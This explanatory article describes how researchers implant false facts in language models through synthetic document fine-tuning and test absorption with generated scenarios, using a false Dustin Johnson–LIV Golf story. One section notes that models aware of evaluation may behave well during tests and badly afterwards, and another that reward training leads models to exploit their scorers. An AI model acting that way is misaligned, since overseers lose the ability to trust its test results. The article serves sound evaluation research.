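# Testing whether a language model has absorbed a false history: injected facts and the scenarios it then generates

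## What the test asks

A large language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, following patterns it learned from an enormous amount of text. Many of those patterns amount to facts about the past, such as who won an election or which company bought another. Researchers can replace such a fact with a false one, called an *injected fact*, by training the model further on texts that contain the falsehood, changing some of the model's internal numbers directly, or stating the falsehood in the text they give the model to work from. Finding out how thoroughly the model has absorbed the false fact is much harder. One test is to ask the model for a piece of writing in which the altered event would matter, such as a news report or a plan, and check whether this *generated scenario* fits the false history or the real one. No standard benchmark exists for this test,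 and most published studies cover only part of it.

### Dustin Johnson and LIV Golf

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that the American golfer Dustin Johnson turned down $200 million from LIV Golf in June 2022 and stayed with the PGA Tour out of loyalty to traditional values. The PGA Tour is the leading professional circuit in the United States. LIV Golf was a breakaway rival, funded by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, that ran from 2022 to 2026.

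The story is false but plausible. Johnson said in February 2022 that he was "fully committed" to the PGA Tour, but four months later he resigned his membership after reportedly signing with LIV for $125 million (The Washington Times, 2022). Two days after he announced his resignation, the PGA Tour suspended the 17 members who were playing in LIV's first event, including Johnson (Kidwai, 2022, *The PGA tour just suspended 17 major golf stars*).

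Johnson went on to win the Boston event in September, and in October he secured the individual title and $18 million by finishing 16th in Bangkok, as BusinessLIVE's *Johnson pockets $18m as inaugural LIV Series champion* (2022) reported. He led Branden Grace of South Africa by 42 points with one individual event left, and Sports Illustrated's *Dustin Johnson Wins Inaugural LIV Golf Individual Championship* reports that a win in that event earned only 40. He also captained 4Aces GC, the four-man team that won the season-ending team championship in Miami, as CBS Sports' *2022 LIV Golf in Miami leaderboard, scores* (2022) records.

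Suppose a researcher trains a model on the false version and asks it whether Johnson joined LIV Golf in 2022. The model answers that he refused. Asked next for a review of LIV's first season, the same model may well write that Johnson clinched the title in Bangkok. Nothing in the software forces the two outputs to agree. The direct question closely resembles the new training material, but the request for a review draws on everything the model has picked up about that season, and much of that involves Johnson. Almost every sentence of LIV Golf's own account of the 4Aces' year depends on him: he drafts a line-up, overhauls it after fifth place in London, wins four team events in a row and ends up as "the biggest singular star of the inaugural season".

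A review that says Johnson won the title *reverts* to the real history. If someone else wins and Johnson appears only as the star who stayed away, or not at all, the review *follows* the injected fact. A review that covers only the golf courses and crowd sizes is *silent*, since it would read the same under either history.

### Where a model keeps a fact

The numbers inside a model are its weights, and Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. During original training, the model guesses the next word across a vast collection of text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the right word more probable. The sentence "Johnson won" becomes probable because many articles contained it, or contained things that make sense only if it is true, not because anyone entered Johnson's title as a record in a table. This is why one fact can show up in so many kinds of output,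 and why it is hard to replace.

A model's original training covers events only up to a date called its knowledge cutoff. Johnson's move to LIV came before Llama's cutoff, so the model's weights already contain information that conflicts with the injected fact. Slocum and colleagues classify the injected fact as false but conceivable, because it contradicts the model's training data but not basic knowledge of how the world works.

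Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of texts. The procedure is much the same as before, and no step removes the influence of the old articles, so the model can retain both the old and new accounts. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). In one of its written-out chains of reasoning, the model mentioned 350°F as common advice but settled on 450°F.

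A prompt is the text a model receives when it is used, including the user's question and any standing instructions from whoever runs the system. A prompt stating that Johnson stayed with the PGA Tour doesn't change the model's weights. It affects the output only while it remains in the model's context.

### Reciting a fact and using it

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it does. By that definition, a direct answer that matches the injected fact is very weak evidence of belief, because it tests only one of thousands of behaviours. A person who had come to think that Johnson did not move to LIV would also be surprised to see him lifting its trophy. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives a similar example, in which a model trained on the discovery of a new planet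 in 2025 might also assign a higher probability to astronomy textbooks changing in 2026.

Slocum and colleagues used this idea in several of their tests. To check the cake claim, they asked the model for the right oven temperature, and also asked it to write software for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

One of their experiments fixed the amount of training text at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At the low end, the documents all paraphrased one description of the false world. At the high end, they were a varied mixture of invented documents. Variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but a large difference to whether it used the false fact in less directly related tasks and reasoning. So a model trained on paraphrases can answer direct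 questions about as well as one trained on varied documents and still do worse on something like the season review.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. A model that Slocum and colleagues had trained to treat gravity as following an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when they showed it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong. Apparently, no single test can settle what the model treats as true.

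It is hard to predict how far a change will carry beyond the training material. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes it as still unclear when models generalise from new training data. In its experiments with liberal and conservative conversations, the shift in a model's political answers shrank as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training data, although the shift still affected behaviour on a separate task. If the effect of injected facts weakens in a similar way, the review is a harder test than the quiz, and a passing mention of Johnson in a story about something else would be harder still.

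### Counterfactual history

Historians have long done a version of this exercise by hand. In counterfactual history, they change one event and reason about what would have followed. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, draws on Catherine Gallagher's *Telling It Like It Wasn't* (2018), which traces the genre from theological arguments about divine providence to military and economic history. Serious counterfactual history tries to identify causes. For example, to work out which diplomatic, political and economic forces shaped the decades after the American Civil War, a historian might suppose that the Confederacy won and use period documents to constrain the speculation.

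The same reasoning applies to Johnson. If he refuses the offer, the 4Aces need another captain, and the PGA Tour presumably suspends 16 players instead of 17. The $18 million goes to someone else, but the false history doesn't establish who. Grace was second in the October standings, but without Johnson, everyone who finished behind him in a tournament moves up a place, and some of them earn more points. Other players might also have hesitated to leave without him.

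Slocum and colleagues found that a false fact can leave its consequences open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the Earth's year might change length, or something else might keep it the same. They therefore wrote a description of each false world several paragraphs long, which they call a *universe context*, and implanted that instead of a single sentence.

The historian imagining a Confederate victory knows throughout that the Confederacy lost. A capable model asked to imagine that Johnson refused can likewise write a decent alternative season. This shows that the model can reason from a premise, but not what it would write if nobody had asked it to imagine anything. A test of absorption should therefore check whether the false event appears as ordinary background when the request contains no hint of a supposition.

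### Who wants to know

Safety researchers have the most urgent need to know whether a model has absorbed a false belief. A model that can tell it is being evaluated may behave well during the evaluation and badly afterwards. To get around this, Sutradhar and Roger describe giving the model a false belief during the evaluation, such as that it is not being evaluated. Researchers also implant beliefs to build *model organisms*, which are models with a known peculiarity that others can use to try out detection methods, and to overwrite dangerous technical knowledge with plausible falsehoods. None of these uses works if the model merely recites the belief. If it answers "this is not a test" but plans its actions as though an examiner were reading, a good result won't show how it behaves when it thinks it is not being evaluated.

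Implanting beliefs is more necessary in some cases than in others. When Sutradhar and Roger tried their own method in audits of a small model, their preliminary results were negative, partly because small models often acted as if they believed a staged situation when an ordinary prompt described it.

Developers who maintain models want to update them on events after the knowledge cutoff without retraining them from scratch. Their injected facts are true and the stored ones are out of date, but the test is the same. For example, LIV Golf closed in 2026. A developer who has corrected an older model on that point wants it to answer "Does LIV Golf still exist?" correctly, and also to leave out LIV events when a user asks for a 2027 calendar of professional golf.

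Scholars who want to simulate altered pasts depend on the generated text most of all, because it is their experimental result. Wilkens gives the example of a twentieth century without James Joyce. Critics often make claims about Joyce's influence but cannot rerun the century to check them. A model that wrote as if Joyce had never published might provide a new kind of evidence. But if the model only stopped mentioning his name, its prose would still show his influence, and the scholar could mistake text shaped by the real twentieth century for evidence about one without him.

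### What a result can show

If the injected fact has replaced the real one in what the model draws on when it writes, a scenario that depends on the event should match the false account, while the unmodified model should follow the real account when given the same request. If the two models differ in this way over many repetitions, the injection is the likely cause.

The comparison with the unmodified model matters because a text can fit the false account by accident. Slocum and colleagues saw this with events after the knowledge cutoff. They paired surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, with false versions in which the surprise never happened. Their unmodified model already scored high for agreement with the false versions because the uneventful outcome was the more plausible guess.

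How much a single result should count depends on a ratio:

P(follow | absorbed) ÷ P(follow | not absorbed)

The numerator of the ratio is the chance that a model follows the injected fact if it has absorbed it, and the denominator is the chance that it does so if it has not. As a hypothetical example, a model that has absorbed the Johnson story might fail to present him as champion in nine out of ten reviews, while an unmodified model might do so by mistake in one out of ten. The ratio is then nine, so a review without Johnson as champion is good evidence that the model has absorbed the story.

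The review stops being good evidence if the model may be following the false fact without believing it, because the context seems to call for it. If a model that is only playing along leaves Johnson out of eight reviews in ten, the ratio against that alternative drops to just over one, and the review is almost no help in distinguishing belief from playing along. This alternative is plausible because Slocum and colleagues found that models with a false fact in their prompt used it in tasks about as often as fine-tuned models did, then often abandoned it when a second model argued against it.

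The test can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a model leaves out the injected fact because the scenario didn't need it. Slocum and colleagues also implanted an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices at certain ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, credited to a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi. When they asked for a plan to repair a trading program, the fine-tuned model cited Marconi's research and built the theory into its plan. A model whose weights they had edited directly also computed Fibonacci levels in its plan. Real traders use those levels too, so only a reference to the invented theory or to Marconi could have shown that the plan drew on the false fact.

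How such texts are counted depends on the scorer. Slocum and colleagues used a second language model, a *judge model*, and gave it different instructions for different tests. For practical tasks like the trading plan, it had to label a generic answer as ambiguous, which excluded that answer from the count. For questions about the consequences of a fact, it was told to generally treat failure to mention the false fact as agreement with the real one. The same golf article that never mentions Johnson could therefore be excluded under the first set of instructions and count as a reversion under the second.

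## Choosing the false event and scoring the generated scenarios

The scoring rule can determine whether a golf article counts as a reversion or is left out of the count, so the researcher needs to choose the rule before reading any output. The researcher also needs to choose the event, the list of things it should change, the prompts and the comparison models by then. None of these decisions requires a trained model, and bad decisions are hard to correct afterwards.

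### How strongly the model's knowledge opposes the event

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 facts into four categories that roughly track how hard a fact is to implant. Sutradhar and Roger reused the categories for a bank of 10,280 false facts and stored a true counterpart with each one.

| Category | What the model already knows | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Nothing about the event itself | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
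| Before the cutoff | Reports of what really happened | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Specialist knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Basic science or history that rules it out | The Berlin Wall was a hoax by Western intelligence services until late 1989 |

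Events from before the model's training cutoff work best for a scenario test. The training data covers the real event, so the model has a definite account to revert to, and ordinary news stories, plans and profiles depend on such events. In August 2022, for example, 59% of voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the false version that Slocum and colleagues implanted, the amendment passed by 52% to 48% and triggered a ban on abortion after six weeks of pregnancy. It would be hard to write a story set in a Kansas abortion clinic the following year without assuming one of these outcomes.

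A subtle falsehood gives the model fewer chances to show what it has absorbed. For example, a novel set in ancient Rome would read the same whether or not Roman concrete absorbs methane. An engineer's report on a harbour wall might depend on it, but the scorer would need to know enough chemistry to notice the difference.

An egregious falsehood changes too much about the world. Under an inverse-cube law of gravity, a planet nudged off a circular orbit would spiral into its star or drift away from it, so a story consistent with the law could not be set in a stable solar system. A model that writes an ordinary story about a lighthouse keeper may have rejected the law, or it may have ignored the law to keep the story readable. Falsehoods like this are more useful for finding where an injection method fails.

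When the event falls after the training cutoff, the model has not learned what really happened. A scenario that matches the real history is then a good guess rather than a fact recalled from training.

### Why a surprising event makes its false version plausible

The model's guess is often the false version, because Slocum and colleagues looked for newsworthy events, and events tend to make the news when few people expected them. For example, Bashar al-Assad had survived thirteen years of civil war when his government fell in December 2024, so a model whose training data stopped a year earlier would reasonably expect him to be in power in 2025.

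As a hypothetical example, if the unmodified model keeps Assad in office in 90 out of 100 news reports, even a perfect injection can add only ten more. A false event that would have surprised everyone leaves much more room. If nothing happened in the real history but a government fell in the false one, the unmodified model will almost never write the false version, so even a handful of reports containing it are strong evidence that the injection worked.

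Models also refuse some questions about recent events. When Slocum and colleagues asked directly about events after the cutoff, the unmodified model declined about half the time, with the explanation that the event was too recent, and the fine-tuned models declined about 20% of the time. The published scores exclude these refusals, so the unmodified and fine-tuned models may have been scored on rather different selections of questions.

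A researcher can estimate how plausible a false event is before training the model on it. Slocum and colleagues had the unmodified model rate each false fact from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), but these ratings only weakly predicted how well training would implant the fact. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it placed on the false one. That probability explained close to 60% of the variation between facts for most of their measures of belief.

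Sutradhar and Roger used a simpler filter when they took false claims from two public datasets. From 300 candidates in each, they kept the claims that the unmodified model rejected, then picked 25 that were clearly false and well formed. A scenario test can do the same by running the scenario prompts on the unmodified model and discarding any event for which it already writes the false history. The baseline should then be measured on fresh outputs. Some events will pass the filter by luck, so reusing the same outputs would understate how often the unmodified model writes the false history.

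### What should change and what should stay the same

The next job is to write down what the false event would change, sorted by distance. A consequence one step away follows directly from the event, a consequence two steps away follows from one of those, and so on. For Johnson, the list might begin like this:

| Distance | False history | Real history |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Johnson stays a PGA Tour member and plays in no LIV event | He resigned and played LIV's first season |
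| Two steps | Someone else wins LIV's individual title, and someone else captains the 4Aces | Johnson did both |
| Three steps | A preview of LIV's 2023 season introduces a different defending champion | Johnson was the defending champion |

Sorting by distance shows where the injection stops having an effect. For example, a model may leave Johnson out of LIV's first tournament but still introduce him as the defending champion a year later.

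The list should also include facts that the false event leaves unchanged. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem using five-sentence stories. Its dataset, TimeTravel, contains 29,849 rewritten endings. One crowdworker replaced the second sentence of a story with one that contradicted it. Another then edited the last three sentences as little as possible until the story made sense again.

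In one story, a man called Alec buys lettered blocks, his daughter makes words with them, and he is happy to see her verbal ability developing. The replacement sentence says that Alec can't afford new blocks. In the rewritten ending, he makes some himself, his daughter still makes words, and the final sentence doesn't change. Qin and colleagues use the term *causal invariance* for what stays the same under the altered conditions.

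The replacement sentence also had to be on the same topic as the original, fit the story's opening, and make at least one sentence of the ending inappropriate. The last requirement applies directly to historical events, because a false event that rules out nothing in the real record can't show up in any scenario.

The language models tested sometimes changed the story too little and sometimes too much. In one story, a boy named Rob trips over another player in a soccer match, apologises and ends up playing the best game of his life. In the altered version, he takes up the guitar. After training on the human rewrites, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had Rob trip over the guitar, apologise and play "the best song of his life". Without any training on the stories, GPT-2 abandoned the plot and sent him on tour with a band.

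An account of LIV's first season can fail in the same ways. A model might mention that Johnson stayed with the PGA Tour and still have him win the LIV title in October, which is a reversion. Or it might write that LIV collapsed because he stayed away, which fits neither history. To catch this kind of exaggeration, the researcher can count broken invariants separately. LIV should still begin in June 2022 with Saudi money and visit Boston, Bangkok and Miami, and the PGA Tour should still suspend the other players who joined. The scorer should accept any champion except Johnson.

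TimeTravel is some way from a test of absorption, because the model reads the altered sentence as part of its input.

### Choosing where the histories part

These lists are easier to draw up when the two histories diverge on a definite date. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests creating such a split by reversing the outcomes of some past events. For example, a SpaceX Starship launch that succeeded in March 2024 would fail instead. The paper's aim is to train models to forecast, and unaltered past events make poor training material because the model already knows how they ended.

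The researcher would first ask the model how likely the event looked at various earlier dates, then choose as the *divergence date* one when the outcome was uncertain, say January, with a 60% chance of success. Genuine documents cover the period before that date. A language model then writes dated news reports for the period after it in chronological order, perhaps beginning with odd readings from an engine test, and the researcher checks that they are consistent.

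Lee and colleagues propose this but don't test it. The model's estimate may be unreliable, because a model that knows the launch succeeded may not be able to judge how things looked in January. Press reports or betting odds from the time would be a safer guide. For Johnson, the press reports are enough. He had publicly committed to the PGA Tour in February 2022, so the false history can diverge from the real one at the beginning of June without having to explain any earlier events. The Berlin Wall hoax has no such date, because it starts in 1961 and has to account for 28 years of photographs, escapes and speeches.

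A divergence date also determines when the scenarios should be set. A story set before June 2022 cannot show whether the model has absorbed the false history, because the two histories are identical until then.

### Writing prompts that need the event but never name it

Qin and colleagues preferred having models write endings over giving them multiple-choice questions, because a model choosing between two options can exploit quirks in how people wrote them. Writing an ending makes that harder, if the request doesn't give the answer away.

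Sutradhar and Roger wrote 22 prompts for each of 25 facts: eight practical tasks, six questions about consequences and eight numerical estimates. One of the false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The prompts for it included a request for an itinerary for visitors to Canada's capital, a question about which national capital in North America is the highest, and a request to estimate the elevation of Canada's capital in metres. Of these, the itinerary is the closest to a generated scenario.

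Such prompts can easily contain unintended hints. The itinerary request included an instruction to keep climate, terrain and altitude in mind, which would be unusual for a trip to Ottawa. In Slocum and colleagues' trading task, the user mentions that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which is most of the invented theory. Another of Sutradhar and Roger's prompts was about the number of years between Facebook's founding and Python's creation "based on this account". The model could read that phrase as a request to accept a premise for the sake of argument.

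Suitable requests for the Johnson story might be:

- the opening page of a magazine preview of LIV Golf's 2023 season
- an outline for a four-part documentary about the 4Aces
- a wall panel for a museum exhibition on professional golf in 2022

A request for an article about "the stars who stayed loyal to the PGA Tour" would be a poor choice because it points to the false account.

Prompts that avoid hinting at the false event will produce some scenarios that never mention it. Many previews of the 2023 season, for example, will discuss new signings but not the defending champion. An instruction to name the champion in the first paragraph would fix that, but it would also effectively turn the scenario into a direct question about who won. It is probably better to generate more scenarios and accept that some won't mention the champion.

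A pilot run can show whether a prompt's outputs depend on the event. The researcher gives the prompt to the unmodified model several times with the false account in the context and several times with the real one, then asks a reader who doesn't know which was used each time to sort the outputs by account. If the reader can't tell them apart, the researcher should drop the prompt. A few prompts should concern only the invariants, such as a description of the course in Bangkok. If the trained model mentions Johnson's loyalty there too, it may be repeating its training material whenever golf comes up.

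### Comparison models

The unmodified model should receive every prompt that the trained model receives, because one badly worded prompt can elicit the false version more often than the others do.

Comparing the trained model with one that has the false fact in its prompt shows whether training achieved anything that a paragraph of text could not. The comparison is fair only if the paragraph is good, so Slocum and colleagues had another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, write 20 sets of standing instructions, each meant to be as convincing as possible. They then picked the set that did best when the model being tested read the true and false accounts side by side and chose which was more likely.

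Another useful comparison is with a model prompted to role-play. Slocum and colleagues told a model to "pretend that the following false fact is true" and to answer every question accordingly. Scenarios generated under such a prompt show how often a model follows the false account when it is only pretending.

The remaining control is a model given the same amount of training on neutral text. Fine-tuning can change a model's style, shorten its answers or weaken its memory of golf in general, and any of these could reduce the number of reversions without the model absorbing anything about Johnson. The neutral documents should match the false ones in number, length and format, and could cover the real 2022 season. Slocum and colleagues used a similar control when they tested the model's internal activations. They implanted 20 true facts by the same method as 20 false ones, so that a classifier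 couldn't succeed merely by detecting machine-written training material.

Their main fine-tuning runs also mixed 40,000 ordinary web documents with the 40,000 synthetic ones. This mix doesn't replace a neutral control, because the same model is still trained on both.

A result from Sutradhar and Roger suggests that the neutral control matters. They gave models a false fact and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared among the ten words that the middle layers pointed to most strongly. The average count was 0.534 for the unmodified model, 0.324 for models trained on some other false fact, and 0.006 for models trained on the fact they were given. About two-fifths of the drop therefore seems to come from training on invented documents in general rather than from training on the particular fact.

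### Counting the scenarios

Once the scenarios exist, each one gets a single label. Let F be the number that follow the injected fact, C the number that revert to the real history, and S the number that are silent. Three fractions are useful:

- F/(F+C) is the share that follow among scenarios that take a side
- F/(F+C+S) is the share that follow among all scenarios
- C/(F+C+S) is the share that revert among all scenarios

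The following invented example has two models, each of which has written 200 scenarios.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow (F) | 90 | 30 |
| Revert (C) | 30 | 10 |
| Silent (S) | 80 | 160 |
| F/(F+C) | 75% | 75% |
| F/(F+C+S) | 45% | 15% |
| C/(F+C+S) | 15% | 5% |

By the first fraction the models are equally good. By the second, model A uses the false history three times as often. By the third, model B looks better, because it reverts in only 5% of its scenarios, but it manages this mostly by saying nothing either way. The first two fractions differ only in how they treat silence:

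F/(F+C) = [F/(F+C+S)] ÷ [1 − S/(F+C+S)]

For model A, this is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, and for model B it is 0.15 ÷ 0.20. Both come to 0.75.

If the control model trained on neutral text also leaves the event out of about 80 of its 200 scenarios, the prompts probably explain model A's omissions. In that case, the injection may have taught model B to avoid the subject, since it leaves the event out twice as often.

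Published studies report different fractions. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers to their direct questions, which gives the first fraction, so both models would have scored 75%. Sutradhar and Roger divided by every combination of fact and question so that all their models would share a denominator, which would give scores of 45% and 15%. Their main figure is stricter because an answer also fails if the model names the prompt as the source of the fact.

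The judge's instructions can also change the percentages. For questions about consequences, Slocum and colleagues counted silence as agreement with the real account. Under that rule, model B would be scored as reverting 85% of the time. For numerical estimates, they instead told the judge to count an answer as agreeing with the real account only if it contained a specific true detail, such as an oven at 350°F. Readers need to know F, C and S separately to compare percentages across these tests.

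Some texts mix the false history with the real one. Sutradhar and Roger quote an answer from a model injected with the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The model defends the false date at length, but in the same paragraph mentions that Rob Janoff designed the company's logo in 1977. Their judge counted the answer as belief. A stricter scorer would call it a reversion, because the logo would predate the company by 18 years. Such slips are among the most informative outputs in a long scenario, so it makes sense to record mixed texts separately and report the result with and without them.

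### Errors by the judge

Both studies used a judge model because reading thousands of scenarios by hand is slow. Sutradhar and Roger gave their judge a description of each world without saying which was real. Slocum and colleagues told theirs which account was false for the questions about consequences and the numerical estimates. Hiding that information is safer, but it is of limited help for an event before the cutoff, because a capable judge will have learned from its training data that Johnson joined LIV.

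Even a small error rate can reverse a comparison. If the judge in the invented example mistakes one in ten silent scenarios for one that follows the false history, model A gains 8 false positives and model B gains 16. When silent scenarios are excluded from the denominator, model A's score rises from 75% to 77%, but model B's rises to 82%, so model B appears better. When they are included, the scores are 49% and 23%, and the order stays correct. Excluding silent scenarios therefore makes the score most sensitive to these errors when many scenarios are silent.

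The judge's instructions can reduce this kind of error. For practical tasks, Slocum and colleagues told the judge to look for details that the model could not have inferred from the task's wording. This would help with the trading prompt, where a model could work out much of the theory from the user's hints.

People still need to check the labels. Sutradhar and Roger read a sample of the judge's output, but they don't report how often they disagreed with it. A more useful check would draw a fixed number of texts from each label, hide both the label and the model's name, and publish the disagreements. Sampling by label matters because a random sample from model B would be mostly silent texts, with very few of the follows that its score depends on.

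Sutradhar and Roger give one figure for how often automatic scoring can go wrong. They trained a model with rewards for acting on a false fact without citing the prompt, and in an early version 17% of the rewarded responses were not genuine cases of belief. If the same proportion applied to model A, about 15 of its 90 follows would be spurious. That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary judge, because training rewards a model for exploiting weaknesses in whatever scores it.

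### How certain the result is

Two hundred scenarios sound like a large sample, but they may come from only ten prompts with 20 outputs each. If the model names Johnson as defending champion in one preview of the 2023 season, it will probably do so in the next, so the second preview adds little. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

n is the total number of scenarios, m is the number per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the outputs from one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than outputs from different prompts) to 1 (identical in outcome). With 200 scenarios, 20 per prompt and ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. The 95% margin of error around model A's score of 45% grows from roughly 7 percentage points to roughly 22.

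Events matter in the same way. A thousand scenarios about Johnson can show precisely what one model does with one golfer, but they show almost nothing about whether the method would work for the Kansas vote. Slocum and colleagues plotted a separate point for each fact, with error bars for the standard deviation across facts. The fact is the right unit of analysis, but the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between facts, not how precisely the study estimates their average. Three of their four categories contain only five facts each. If the scores of five facts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval around their mean extends about 25 points in each direction.

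A practical way to calculate the uncertainty is a two-stage bootstrap, which resamples the data. The researcher draws events at random from the original list, allowing repeats, then draws prompts within each event in the same way, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the scores gives the interval. Sutradhar and Roger used a single-stage bootstrap for a test with 24 pairs of real and fictional names, resampling the pairs. In another experiment, they ran one office scenario 120 times per condition and calculated intervals over the runs. Those intervals describe chance variation within that scenario, but not how results would vary across scenarios.

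Using more events with fewer scenarios each would give a better estimate for the same amount of generated text. But it would take more training compute, because fine-tuning on synthetic documents usually requires a new run for every set of injected facts, whereas generating another thousand scenarios from an existing model takes very little compute.

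## Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

In *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), one language model writes thousands of texts that treat the injected fact as true, and the model under study trains on them as if they were more of its original training data. Slocum and colleagues injected the Johnson story this way, adapting a pipeline that Wang, Griffin and colleagues had published six months earlier in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025).

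### From one story to 40,000 documents

The pipeline starts with the universe context, which for Johnson covers LIV's $200 million offer, his refusal in June 2022 and his reasons. A language model condenses this into a list of key facts. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention the fact, proposes specific documents of each type, and writes several versions of each. One branch for Johnson might look like this:

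- Key fact: Johnson turned down $200 million from LIV
- Document type: a newsletter for sports agents
- Document idea: an issue on how sponsors reward loyalty, with Johnson as the main example
- Documents: several versions of that issue, with different wording and details

The branching is meant to produce variety, because a model asked 40,000 times for an article about Johnson's refusal would write much the same article each time.

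Even a branching pipeline produces repetitive documents. Practitioners who built SDF datasets in 2026 found the name Sarah Chen 439,000 times in their documents. They added some randomly chosen names to the generation prompt, along with a list of names and phrases to avoid. They also recommend reading about five documents and correcting the universe context before generating thousands more.

In the last step, the language model critiques and revises each document. This removes placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and any sentences that state the real fact. Without this step, an article might have Johnson refuse LIV's money in the first paragraph and captain a LIV team in the fourth, and the model being fine-tuned would train on both histories.

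In April 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that revising the synthetic documents greatly strengthened belief, and that training on some facts succeeded only with revision. In June they published a correction. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted the false world and revision was correcting those errors. With the bug fixed, revision helped less. Their other results didn't change. Slocum and colleagues later found that one round of revision helped, while a second made no difference or did slight harm.

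The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), so 40,000 of them came to about 20 million tokens. Generating that much text cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

### The training step

Slocum and colleagues put a short, fixed tag in front of every synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection of web text. They then trained Llama on the mixture. The training minimises a loss of the same kind as in original training, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token:

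L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 0 for tokens in the tag and 1 for all others, and M is the number of tokens with mₜ = 1.

Suppose a document says that Johnson "decided to stay", and the model gives "stay" a probability of 2%. That token adds 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 50%, it adds only 0.7. The formula doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. A model can lower its loss either by treating Johnson's refusal as a fact or by memorising how the documents phrase it. Varied documents presumably help because memorised phrases are less useful for predicting them.

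Training doesn't have to change all 70 billion weights directly. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W as it was and learns a correction made from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and columns contains about 67 million numbers, while B and A at rank 64 together contain about 1 million. For Llama, Wang and colleagues mostly used a rank of 64, an α of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001.

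A low LoRA rank saves memory but slows the injection. With rank 1, Slocum and colleagues got much weaker results after one pass through the documents, but ten passes made up most of the difference. Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights worked better than LoRA for implanting egregious falsehoods in Llama.

### Why the tag and the web pages are there

Without these precautions, the model brings up the injected fact where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous backing from an advisory committee. The model then mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

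When every training document is about the same subject, a model can lower its loss by predicting that subject from the first word of any text. The tag is a more reliable cue, so the model can learn to predict text about Johnson after the tag and ordinary text everywhere else. The web pages have no tag, so predicting Johnson there increases the loss. Because of the mask, the model isn't trained to write the tag itself.

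Slocum and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The model mentioned the injected fact more often in unrelated answers when they left out the web pages, and it absorbed the fact less well when they left out the mask. Even with all the parts included, their models brought up the subject somewhat more often than the unmodified model did.

In a scenario test, this habit could be mistaken for absorption, because it leaves fewer silent scenarios and raises the share of follows among all scenarios. Prompts about the invariants help to detect it.

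Practitioners who use SDF to prepare models for safety tests have had the opposite problem. Their models answered direct questions about the injected fact correctly, but the fact didn't affect their behavior in the test. To make the fact more prominent, the practitioners dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. They also wrote documents closer to the test situation and pasted the test prompts in front of the training documents. Pasting in the prompts improved recall the most, but it made some models produce text resembling web pages instead of assistant responses.

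Those last two remedies would spoil a scenario test. If the training documents include previews of LIV's 2023 season, a generated preview that follows the false history may do little more than imitate them. The researcher should therefore decide which types of text the scenarios will use and keep those types out of the training set.

The same practitioners trained on fewer, longer documents, about 9,600 at roughly 2,100 tokens each. For the same total amount of training, three passes through a smaller set often worked better than one pass through a larger set. They advise testing the model at several points during training. This would also suit a scenario test, because the model may answer direct questions correctly before the scenarios it generates follow the false history.

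OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reportedly continued past the end of its answer in 2% to 10% of responses, producing random tokens or text resembling a web document. A judge model should not score this extra text as part of the scenario, because it might contain a fragment of a training document.

### Wang's four measures

To find out whether the injection had worked, Wang and colleagues wrote universe contexts in pairs, one false and one true, and generated questions from each pair automatically. Their four measures would look like this for Johnson:

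| Measure | What the model does | Example for Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | Picks one of four answers to a question about the false account. The true account may not be among them | What reason did Johnson give for refusing LIV's offer? |
| MCQ Distinguish | Chooses between an answer from the true account and one from the false account | Did Johnson join LIV in 2022 or stay with the PGA Tour? |
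| Open-Ended Belief | Answers in its own words, and a judge model decides which account the answer fits | What happened between Johnson and LIV in 2022? |
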